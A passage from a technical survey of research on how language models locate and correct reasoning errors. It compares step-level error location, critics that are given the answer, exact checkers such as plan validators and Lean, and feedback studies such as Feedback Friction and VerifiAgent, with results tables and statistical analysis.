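Telling the model where the error was raised accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K and lowered it by two or three points on SVAMP. The locations were much less accurate than in the backtracking experiment, which may explain why the results differ. To locate a first error at step 3, a scorer must judge all three steps correctly. If it is right about 81% of steps and its errors are independent, it does this only 53% of the time. The better scorer also led to more repairs in every column, as expected if inaccurate locations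 were the problem.

Havrilla and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a correct prefix can be a bad place to continue from, even when the error is located perfectly. For example, if a generator struggles to divide by fractions and its prefix leads straight to such a division, it has to attempt the division again, whereas if it restarted, it might find a method that avoids it. The prefix calculation left this out because it assumed that every step had the same chance of success.

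The paper's headline result is that the 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 65%. Error location didn't produce that gain by itself, because the system wrote one revision of each kind and used the final-answer scorer to choose among the two revisions and the original. The problems the two kinds of revision fixed also overlapped considerably, although the paper describes them as largely different. For the 13B model on GSM8K, their repair rates add up to 56.4%, but at least one revision repaired only 41.2% of wrong solutions, so both repaired the same 15.2%, more than half of what each repaired. Some of the remaining benefit would come from any second attempt.

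### How well models now find the first error

GPT-4's 52.9% is out of date, but no single figure has replaced it, because accuracy depends heavily on the kind of solution. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) shows how far models have come on artificial problems. Each model checked 100 computer-generated symbolic solutions with 7 to 10 steps. GPT-4o found the first unsupported step in 16.0% of them and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%.

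Scores are lower on *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning. Like ProcessBench, it reports an F1 score, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) defines as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. GPT-5.5 scored 60.6 on the mixed problems. It was correct on 54.3% of the flawed solutions and wrongly reported errors in 31.5% of the correct ones. On deductive problems it scored 35.2, slightly below a 72-billion-parameter step scorer at 36.7.

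Models can still miss the first wrong step in a flawed solution when they are shown a reference solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models from 2024 to find that step with and without a reference. On 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.6% with the reference. On 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, it rose from 39.3% to 43.7%.

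The reference helps less than expected because it may solve the problem differently. In the paper's example, the flawed solution introduces an unknown and takes six steps, while the reference takes three steps without one, so there is little to compare line by line. The researchers therefore asked each model to use the reference to write a corrected version of the flawed solution that kept its method, and then to locate the error by comparing the flawed and corrected versions. This raised GPT-4o to 49.4% on the harder set and Llama-3.1-405B from 39.5% to 47.9%.

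The extra draft did not help every model. On the grade-school set, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which is specialised for solving problems, scored 45.0% with no reference but only 19.1% with its own corrected draft. It often copied the original error into the draft and then made up later steps to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating an error in someone else's solution to it.

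How well models located an error also depended on the kind of error. When a solution was based on a misreading of the question, models tended to place the error well after the misreading. For backtracking, this is worse than placing it too early, because the revision keeps the steps that contain the misreading.

### What knowing the answer adds

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder material. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The reference labels, which drew on physicists' annotations and a debate between models, marked errors in 107 solutions, including 24 that reached the right answer.

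Eight models then acted as critics: Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the average share of flawed solutions in which they identified exactly the right step. Its last column covers only the 19 solutions on which the physicists, the model debate and the final label all agreed.

| What the critic sees | All 107 flawed solutions | 19 with agreed labels |
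|---|---|---|
| The problem and the solution | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| The same, plus the right answer presented as unverified | 29.1% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus the right answer presented as known to be correct | 37.9% | 63.2% |
| Its own verdict without the answer, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 41.8% | 69.0% |

These averages mix strong critics with weak ones. Without the answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the clean ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly everything. Part of the difficulty also comes from the labels, since the physicists and the model debate agreed on the step in only 51.4% of the cases where both named one.

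Critics did worse when they saw the solution one step at a time with the later steps hidden, locating 19.6% of the errors exactly. This condition changed several things at once, including the number of verdicts, but the result suggests that trying to stop a generator at its first mistake may be less reliable than checking the finished solution.

Knowing the answer mostly helped critics notice that something was wrong. The share of flawed solutions for which they named no step fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share for which they named a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Among the flawed solutions for which critics named a step, deleting everything from that step onwards would leave no errors 66% of the time without the answer and 58% of the time with it. Giving critics the answer would therefore let the generator revise more flawed solutions, but a larger share of those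 revisions would build on an error.

A further experiment with seven of the critics shows how much their verdicts depended on the answer they were given. Yeadon and colleagues took wrong solutions and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one. In 177 cases, a critic had located the error exactly when given no answer. Critics judged the solution error-free in only two of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one. False answers also led critics to flag error-free solutions, and 83% of those new false alarms named a step inside the reasoning instead of its conclusion. A critic can therefore name a precise step that contains no error because it has already judged the answer wrong.

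### Making errors easier to locate

Besides improving the critic, researchers can have the generator write solutions in which errors are easier to locate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for one thought at a time, where a thought is a single observation, calculation or deduction. The model marks the end of each thought, so the steps have clear boundaries that it chose itself. When a solution fails a check, the same model reads the numbered thoughts, names the first wrong one, and continues from the thoughts before the error.

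The researchers compared this method, Thought-ICS, with the same loop on ordinary continuous reasoning, where the model had to quote the faulty passage. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. With separate thoughts, the text before the reported error was correct about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 45% for continuous reasoning, where models tended to quote a passage that came after the first error. Larger models located errors more precisely.

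These percentages depend on reference labels from three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each picked the first wrong thought, and when the models disagreed, the researchers used the earliest pick. All three agreed only 51% of the time. Quoting a passage is also harder than giving a number, because a small misquotation makes the passage impossible to find. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the numbering alone.

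Continuations from clean prefixes were two to four times as likely to succeed as those from prefixes that still contained an error. This agrees with the backtracking result, though the absolute difference was only about five percentage points per attempt. The result is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign prefixes at random. Problems on which a model misplaces the error may be harder for it to solve.

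When an answer key determined which solutions the loop retried, average accuracy across seven of the models was 67.2% with separate thoughts and 48.1% with continuous reasoning. Some of that gap has little to do with locating errors. On AIME competition problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 24% with continuous reasoning and 65% with separate thoughts before any correction, and correction raised the second score to 70%. The 2,048-token limit on continuous solutions may explain part of the initial difference, since the other format allowed up to 100 thoughts. Correction helped some smaller models more, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 39% to 58% on the hardest problems in the MATH set.

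Multiple-choice results need more caution. Llama-3.2-3B went from 20% to 63% on GPQA with the answer key, but five blind guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time. The paper doesn't report fresh samples checked against the same key, which would have shown how much knowing the error's location helped beyond retrying.

Without an answer key, the loop with a single self-check per round made 10.9% of correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues reduced the damage by returning the original answer when the self-check rejected a solution but the model then couldn't find a wrong thought, or when the loop ran out of rounds. Before this change, loops that ended in these two ways had made 51% and 77% of initially correct answers wrong, respectively.

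With this safeguard, Thought-ICS gained more than Self-Refine on seven of the eight models. Self-Refine shows the generator a written critique, but it also rewrites the whole solution and uses continuous reasoning. Either the rewriting or the continuous reasoning could account for its smaller gains, so the comparison doesn't show whether explanations help. Thought-ICS also produces an explanation, because the model must give its reasoning when it names the wrong thought, but the loop discards that text and continues from the prefix alone. A second run that also gave the generator this text, with the prefix unchanged, would have tested whether the explanation adds anything to the location.

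## Experiments with an exact checker that says more or less

None of the backtracking experiments gave the generator an explanation. Experiments with an exact checker can isolate the effect of an explanation, because everything the checker reports is true. If a generator solves more problems after detailed messages than after bare verdicts, and chance can't account for the difference, the detail must have helped.

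### Four puzzles and three levels of feedback

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used 100 problems in each of four domains and allowed up to 15 rounds per problem. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the vertices of a network so that no two connected vertices match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised, so that picking up a block becomes "attack".

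Ordinary programs can check all of these. For the two planning domains, the researchers used VAL, a validator that follows a plan action by action. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, a 2023 paper on the same kind of loop, lists three faults that VAL can report: an action whose preconditions don't hold, a goal the plan doesn't reach, and an action applied to an invalid object.

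At the lowest level of feedback, GPT-4 learned only that its answer was wrong. At the next level it also received the first error, and at the highest level every error. Game of 24 had no third level because an expression has only one value to report. These are typical first-error messages, in paraphrase:

| Domain | First-error message |
|---|---|
| Game of 24 | The expression equals 18, not 24. |
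| Graph coloring | Vertices 9 and 11 have the same color, but an edge connects them. |
| Blocksworld | Step 7, picking up the red block, fails because the red block isn't clear. |
| Mystery Blocksworld | The second action, "succumb", fails because "pain" isn't true of the object. |

The planning messages give both the location of the error and an explanation of it. No condition gave the location alone, so the experiment can show whether giving both works better than giving only a verdict, but not how much of the benefit comes from the explanation.

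In all three conditions, the prompt kept every earlier attempt and the feedback on it. As a control, the researchers repeatedly asked the original question without the earlier attempts or feedback, until the checker accepted an answer or they reached the limit on samples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
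| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as its own critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh draws | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh draws | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

### Repeated guesses and a reliable stop signal

In every domain, 15 fresh draws did about as well as 15 rounds of verdicts, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Seeing its old mistakes therefore gave GPT-4 no clear advantage. The rounds of verdicts also used more tokens, because each new prompt repeated all the earlier attempts, so the 25-draw row is a fair comparison too.

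Sampling many answers helped only because an exact checker picked out the correct ones. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Blocksworld problems and 6% of the Game of 24 problems, almost the same as with one attempt. With 150 samples and the checker, it solved 70% of the Game of 24 problems. That is close to the 74% reported for Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that searches through partial solutions at a similar cost.

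GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the checker. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It rejected a much smaller share of correct answers in Game of 24 (21%) and Blocksworld (15%). Blocksworld is the only domain where self-critique helped.

Its explanations were worse than its verdicts. It rejected 25 of 40 unexecutable Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 had written, but it never correctly identified the first failing action and the unmet precondition. In graph coloring, it often invented edges.

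Asking GPT-4 to reason before giving a verdict raised its accuracy as a Game of 24 checker from 87.0% to 98.8%, and the loop then solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. A nearly exact critic gets most of the benefit of an exact one. With the same prompt on graph coloring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct solutions, and the loop solved none of the problems.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

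Stechly and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference which of the three levels of feedback the checker gives. The results in three of the four domains fit that conclusion. More detail changed the result by two points in Game of 24 and by at most four in graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, not always upward. But 100 problems per domain is a small sample. In Game of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming the error runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 15, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

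In Blocksworld, by contrast, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. That difference is about 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance even with four domains to choose from. The 15-point lead over 25 fresh draws is less certain, at about 2.7 standard errors. It implies that at least 15 of the problems GPT-4 solved with the message were ones it had failed in all 25 draws. These failures look like the systematic errors for which, by the earlier calculation, explanations should matter most.

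The paper's broader claim, that guessing with a reliable stop signal recovers most of the gain, holds up better. From a base of 40% in Blocksworld, first-error feedback added 47 points and 25 fresh draws added 32. In the 2025 conference version, Stechly and colleagues limit their conclusion about critiques more explicitly to the domains they tested, but still say the three levels differ very little.

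Blocksworld was probably different because its messages come close to identifying what to change. If a message reports that the red block isn't clear, the plan must first move whatever is on top of it. In graph coloring, the message shows that vertex 9 or vertex 11 must change color, but not which new color would avoid conflicts with its other neighbors. In Game of 24, knowing that an expression equals 18 gives almost no help in finding one that equals 24. The paper prints one run on the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, which only need multiplying together. GPT-4 needed seven rounds of feedback. Three of the messages reported only that the expression was malformed, and the last three gave values of 15, 18 and 17.

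GPT-4 gained nothing from the messages in Mystery Blocksworld, even though they have the same logical content as those in Blocksworld and the prompt states all the rules. It apparently used background knowledge of how blocks behave to turn an unmet precondition into a repair, and the disguised words kept it from applying that knowledge. Whether a message shows what to change therefore depends on the generator as well as the message.

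Listing every error did no better than listing only the first (83% against 87%, a difference well within chance). This would make sense if fixing the first error changes the rest of the plan anyway.

### Plan validators before and after reasoning models

The same group had used VAL's messages a year earlier, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). They took 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had failed and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback on each. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the problems in Blocksworld, 70% in Logistics (a domain about moving packages by truck and airplane) and 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. Successful repairs in Blocksworld took 3.7 rounds on average.

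The study that reported the 82% figure had no resampling control, so it couldn't show how many of the repairs depended on detailed feedback. The later experiment included this control. Of the 60 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 failed on one attempt, it solved about 47 (78%) with first-error feedback, 32 (53%) with fresh draws, and 20 (33%) with verdicts. Success rates with detailed feedback were similar in the two studies, but the control shows that many of those repairs didn't need it.

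An earlier workshop paper from the same group, Valmeekam et al.'s *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?*, reported a conflicting result. Whether feedback was binary or detailed made minimal difference to GPT-4's plans. The Blocksworld gain would be more convincing if another group had repeated it.

These results all come from a 2023 model, and newer models solve the same problems with little help. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved 96% of a graph-coloring set on which GPT-4 had solved 16%. They therefore ran the loop on harder problems, with exact checkers and at most ten rounds in the o1-preview runs.

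They didn't vary the messages or include fresh draws, but their numbers allow a rough check. If a model solves an average share $p$ of the problems in one attempt, then $n$ independent draws solve on average at most

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

of them. The draws reach this limit only if every problem is equally hard, and fall short of it otherwise. A loop that beats the limit is doing something more than guessing. The last column below gives the limit, counting the first attempt and every later round as a draw.

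| Test | Model | One attempt | Loop | Limit for fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | o1-preview | 23.6% | 98.2% | 88% |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | o1-preview | 64% | 94% | 100% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | o1-preview | 12.7% | 43.6% | 66% |
| Travel planning | o1-preview | 10% | 65% | 69% |
| Travel planning | o1-mini | 1.7% | 41.1% | 17% |

Fresh draws could account for the graph-coloring and Sokoban results. They are an unlikely explanation for Blocksworld, especially since the problems varied widely in difficulty, with most of o1-preview's first-attempt successes on the shorter plans. The one-attempt rates are noisy, and o1-mini's rests on three successes in 180, but Blocksworld again stands out as the domain where the loop beats guessing. The calculation can't separate the effect of the message from that of seeing earlier attempts,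 and Valmeekam and colleagues note that they can't know how the models used the critiques because OpenAI hides the reasoning.

Repeated cheap guesses remained competitive on easier tasks. GPT-4o-mini, given 50 rounds with an exact checker, solved 97% of a set of calendar-scheduling problems for $2.48, while o1-mini solved 94% in a single pass for $2.70.

### Mathematical constructions

Checkers can also give feedback on competition mathematics when the answer is an object with stated properties. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 such problems. One is to find a square matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. A few lines of code can check a proposed matrix and identify which condition it fails.

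With these messages, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.9%, so it fixed about one in six of its wrong answers. The baseline already included up to two rounds of parser feedback on badly formatted answers. However, the model also got extra attempts and a reliable signal of when to stop, and the experiment had no comparison with verdict-only feedback or fresh draws. It therefore can't show how much the detail in the messages contributed. The checkers also contained some errors, and the researchers later corrected five of them and dropped five problems.

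The gain is modest for such specific feedback, perhaps because the messages describe the failure without indicating a construction that works. A message that a matrix has rank 5 is limited in the same way as a message that an expression equals 18. Parser feedback, which identifies what to change, raised o3-mini's accuracy by 15 points. GPT-5 has since reached 82.0% on the benchmark without the checker's messages.

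### Newer comparisons

*GraphInstruct* (2026) is the closest recent repetition of the three-level design. It gave GPT-4o-mini three rounds to generate graphs that met a list of constraints. Average quality was 0.749 when the model simply retried, 0.795 when it received verdicts, 0.802 when it learned which category of constraint had failed, and 0.810 when it saw the expected and observed values for each constraint. The verdict alone supplied 75% of the gain. The paper nevertheless calls a richer error signal the main way to improve results, which overstates the value of detail as much as the conclusion from GPT-4's table understated it.

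Formal proof offers clearer evidence that detailed feedback helps. In the language Lean, a program checks every step of a proof and returns an error message when one fails. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that removing these messages made a proving model significantly less successful at revising its proofs, even though the prompt still included the failed proof. With the messages and up to five revisions per attempt, the model solved 92.7% of a standard test set using 32 attempts per problem, or at most 192 proofs. Without revision, it needed 8,192 attempts per problem to reach 92.2%. However, the researchers had trained this model for self-correction, so part of the drop without error messages may have occurred because such prompts were unfamiliar to it.

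As a sharper control, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) replaces Lean's true message in the prompt with one from another problem. This separates the effect of the message's information from the effect of seeing any message at all. In 37 of 137 problems for one model, a substitute of the same length and general type was identical to the true message. Feedback from an exact checker can evidently be quite generic, and in those cases no generator could learn anything specific to the problem from it.

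Reasoning models respond to a checker's messages. *interwhen* (2026) replayed saved reasoning from a Qwen3 thinking model with and without the messages. Including them raised the probability of the right answer by 32.6 percentage points on mazes and 7.9 on spatial maps. But the questions had four options, so even a verdict with no explanation would have helped by ruling one out.

A benefit can also fail to show up in success rates. *ShannonProver* (2026) gave an agent writing cryptographic proofs a richer description of the current proof state. On lemmas the agent could prove either way, it made errors at about the same rate with the richer description but used much less of its budget to recover from them.

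In *ClaimScope* (2026), a model judged whether mathematical claims were valid and then revised its verdicts. Across 72 drafts, feedback from a checker produced seven gains and two losses relative to generic feedback, a split that chance would often produce. All seven gains came after the checker confirmed the model's counterexample, which proves a claim invalid. The checker couldn't certify that a claim was valid, and its feedback corrected none of the model's 26 wrong rejections of valid claims.

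Informative feedback can even do harm if it addresses the wrong goal. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) had a model search for witnesses in an audit of specifications for Verus, a program verifier. Three fresh draws succeeded 59.0% of the time, a loop with dummy feedback 49.3%, and the same loop with real feedback 27.1%, about the same as a single draw. The model was supposed to find evidence of incompleteness, but the feedback was about correctness, so it probably steered the model away from that evidence.

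## Experiments with a language model as critic

Few problems have an exact checker, so the critic usually has to be a language model. It can explain errors in any subject, but its explanations may be wrong or give away the solution. Three studies, two from 2025 and one from April 2026, each keep the task fixed and vary the feedback a model critic gives the generator.

### Feedback from a critic that has the answer

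Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, removed most of the critic's errors by showing it the answer. The generator attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the key. If the answer is wrong, the generator receives feedback and tries again, seeing all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops at the first right answer, so the false-alarm rate is zero and accuracy can't fall.

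The researchers used three levels of feedback:

- A verdict tells the generator that its answer was incorrect and asks it to try again.
- For a self-written reflection, the generator sees the correct answer, and a worked solution if there is one, and comments on its own attempt.
- For a reflection by a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini comments on the attempt after seeing the same material.

The prompt for both kinds of reflection asks the critic which steps were wrong or how to reach the correct answer, so one reflection can locate an error, explain it and give a hint. The prompt also tells the critic not to state the correct answer. If the critic states it anyway, a filter replaces it with a placeholder.

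The nine tasks were two mathematics sets (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one of them in base 16. MMLU, MMLU Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA have no worked solutions, so the critic received only the answer for those tasks.

To limit costs, Jiang and colleagues compared the three levels only on Llama models. Final accuracy was higher with self-written reflections than with verdicts, and highest with GPT-4.1 mini's reflections. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4.1 mini's reflections added over verdicts.

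| Generator | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, so it had reached about 47% and 86% with verdicts alone. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Maverick's gain there was eight problems. But all three models improved on both sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

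The verdict condition allowed as many rounds and gave the same reliable stop signal, so the extra gain must come from what the reflections said. But the verdict condition was also a weak baseline because the Llama models ran at temperature 0 and tended to repeat themselves. GPQA has four options per question, so a generator that tried a new letter after each verdict would score 100% by its fourth attempt, yet Maverick was still at 86% after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues also found that models on MMLU often stuck to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. On GPQA, reflections may therefore have helped partly by getting the generator to drop an answer it already had reason to reject. That can't explain the gain on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

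The multiplication task allows a rough comparison between feedback and resampling. Jiang and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3, and on 360 of the 450 ordinary multiplications, at most about 10% of the draws were right. On these 360, the feedback loop raised accuracy from 5.0% to 73.1%. Under the limit used earlier for fresh draws, eleven attempts with a 5% chance each would solve at most 43%, and eleven with a 10% chance at most 69%. The feedback therefore helped more than extra guesses would have. But it also included a plan for the calculation, which splits each number in two and multiplies the parts, with the intermediate values hidden. The gain could come from that plan rather than from any explanation of the errors.

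### What good feedback leaves unsolved

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened below the level the researchers considered attainable. They defined this ceiling as the accuracy of an ideal generator that used all the feedback it received, with an allowance for wrong feedback. After ten rounds, even the best generators were 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The researchers call this shortfall feedback friction.

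Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest generator in the study, started at about 50% on AIME, well ahead of the others, but still fell short of a perfect score. On ordinary multiplication, both versions of Claude 3.7 became nearly perfect. In base 16, no model passed 20%, even though the feedback showed the partial products and hid only the final sum. Such feedback is little help to a generator that can't add in base 16.

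The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify Claude's remaining failures by cause. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample. The table shows the percentage of failures in the two main categories for Claude 3.7, without and with extended thinking. Other causes accounted for at most 7.4% of failures on any task.

| Task | Good feedback not used, without thinking | Good feedback not used, with thinking | Poor feedback, without thinking | Poor feedback, with thinking |
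|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

Poor feedback caused few or none of the failures on AIME and GPQA, where the critic had a worked solution, but a quarter or more of the failures on the two tasks where it had only the answer. A critic can evidently know the right answer and still explain the mistake incorrectly. Some of these percentages also come from very few problems, since a split of 85.7% to 14.3% could be six questions and one.

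Jiang and colleagues call the largest category feedback resistance. The label shows only that the feedback was good and the answer stayed wrong. This could happen because the generator didn't follow feedback it could have followed, as the name suggests, or because it understood the correction but couldn't carry it out. The sorting prompt offered a separate label for problems beyond the model's ability, but the published breakdown doesn't show that label separately.

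The paper's own example of resistance is doubtful. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat and cited the wheat breeder Norman Borlaug, but this was wrong according to the answer key. The feedback didn't include an explanation of what was wrong with wheat, only advice to look for the cereal that breeders first targeted for higher yields. Wheat is a reasonable answer to that, and Scout gave it again.

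In one geometry problem, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. It assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long and answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. Scout then received feedback that the region's boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the segments from the center to the corners, which are generally slanted. When the researchers asked whether it had updated its understanding, Scout said yes and restated the point about the bisectors correctly, but its next solution again used a region with half-length sides and gave 1/4.

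Across models and tasks, generators responded in more than 95% of cases that they understood the feedback, and in more than 96% that they would update. Agreement with a critique is therefore no evidence that the generator will act on it. Records from multi-agent systems also show generators ignoring critiques.

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes and ruled out most of them:

- Familiarity didn't matter in any consistent way. On PopQA, they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a model had met the people and things in a question, and found no clear link with improvement.
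- Longer calculations weren't more resistant. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones.
- The models didn't all fail on the same questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models never solved, all three failed on only 6.9%. On AIME the figure was 35.7%, or 5 of 14 problems.

Confidence is less clear. The researchers first listed overconfidence among the causes they had ruled out, because the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer was a poor predictor of improvement. In the published abstract, Jiang and colleagues instead report that confidence does predict resistance when they measure it by semantic entropy. They drew 50 answers to a question, grouped those that gave the same final answer, and calculated

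$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. Among questions with the lowest entropy, the loop repaired almost none of the initial errors. Among those with higher entropy, it repaired 40% to 80%.

This fits the earlier calculation, in which systematic errors survive retries. But it's weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because the 50 answers were sampled with the feedback already in the prompt. If a generator is given a correct explanation and then produces the same wrong answer 50 times, the low entropy measures the failure to use the feedback, so it can hardly explain that failure.

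Forcing more variety in the answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round did little by itself. Accuracy rose more when the researchers also drew 25 answers per round and discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong one, so repetition is part of the problem, but accuracy still stayed below the ceiling. Combining this filter with bare verdicts would have shown how much of the reflections' advantage the filter could replace.

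### A reason or a remedy, for a new solution or an edit

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the critic. The critic has no answer key, but it can use a Python interpreter, a symbolic solver and a search engine. It looks for gaps in the solution, uses a tool to work on the problem itself, and compares its result with the solution's. When it rejects a solution, it gives a reason for the error and suggests a remedy.

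The generator was also GPT-4o. Han and colleagues gave it the verdict alone, the verdict with the reason, or the verdict with both the reason and the remedy. With each type of feedback, the generator either wrote a new solution or edited the old one. It received only the solutions that the critic had flagged, so the catch rate $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ in the gain formula were the same throughout. Any difference in gain must come from how well the generator fixed wrong solutions and preserved right ones.

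The three test sets were MATH, ProverQA (logic puzzles whose answers are true, false or uncertain) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that require several facts). The table gives accuracy over all problems, including those the critic didn't flag.

| Feedback | MATH, new | MATH, edit | ProverQA, new | ProverQA, edit | StrategyQA, new | StrategyQA, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 69.4 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
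| Verdict | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Verdict and reason | 74.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| Verdict, reason and remedy | 73.4 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 |

Giving the generator the critic's reasons improved its new solutions on MATH. The set has 350 problems, and the critic's reported accuracy implies that it flagged about 90 solutions, roughly 20 of which were correct. When the generator started again knowing only that the critic had judged its solution wrong, the number of correct solutions rose by one. It rose by a further 18 when the generator was also given the reason. Starting again with only the verdict is close to resampling, so the further gain is fairly direct evidence that the reasons contributed something.

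For edits, including reasons led to two more problems solved on MATH, but eight fewer of 300 on ProverQA and one fewer of 229 on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA differences are far too small to interpret. The ProverQA drop is larger, but it could still be due to chance if including reasons fixed some solutions and spoiled others.

New solutions beat edits only when the feedback included a reason, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that they consistently do better is too broad. With a bare verdict, edits did better on all three sets, by seven, four and one problems. When reasons were added, new solutions led by nine, seven and three. An explanation may help a generator most when it isn't also shown its old mistake, which would agree with the earlier finding that models repeat a wrong answer more often when they are shown it.

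The number of possible answers may also matter. On StrategyQA, correctly judging an answer wrong leaves only one option. On ProverQA it leaves two. A reason can then only support the switch to a new answer or discourage it. On MATH, almost any other answer is still possible, so a reason has more to add. This would explain why reasons didn't hurt edits there, but Han and colleagues didn't test it.

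One example shows what a reason and a remedy contain. The problem asks for the smallest $n$ such that exactly half of the fractions from 1/1 to 1/$n$ have terminating decimals. GPT-4o correctly found six such fractions up to 1/10, but in step 4 it treated six as half of ten and answered 10. The critic ran a program and got 12. It gave the error in step 4 as its reason. Its remedy was to check each value of $n$ in turn, but it also stated that the answer is 12.

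This reason gives an explanation without the answer, as a fair test requires, but it also names the step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the location. The remedy gives the result, so it's surprising that the remedies added so little. With them, new solutions got 5 fewer problems right on MATH, 2 more on ProverQA and 1 more on StrategyQA.

### Critiques of steps compared with critiques of answers

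In the loop described at the start, Chen's critic labels every step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gives a correction for each incorrect one. Chen calls this verbal process supervision and compares it with an outcome-level critique, in which the same critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three sentences without referring to any step.

In the main comparison, each generator's critic is the same model running at higher reasoning effort. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best-performing number of rounds for the step-level loop. Majority voting takes the most common of five independent answers and uses no critic. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

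| Test and model | Generator alone | Majority of five | Outcome-level critique | Step-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 94.9 |
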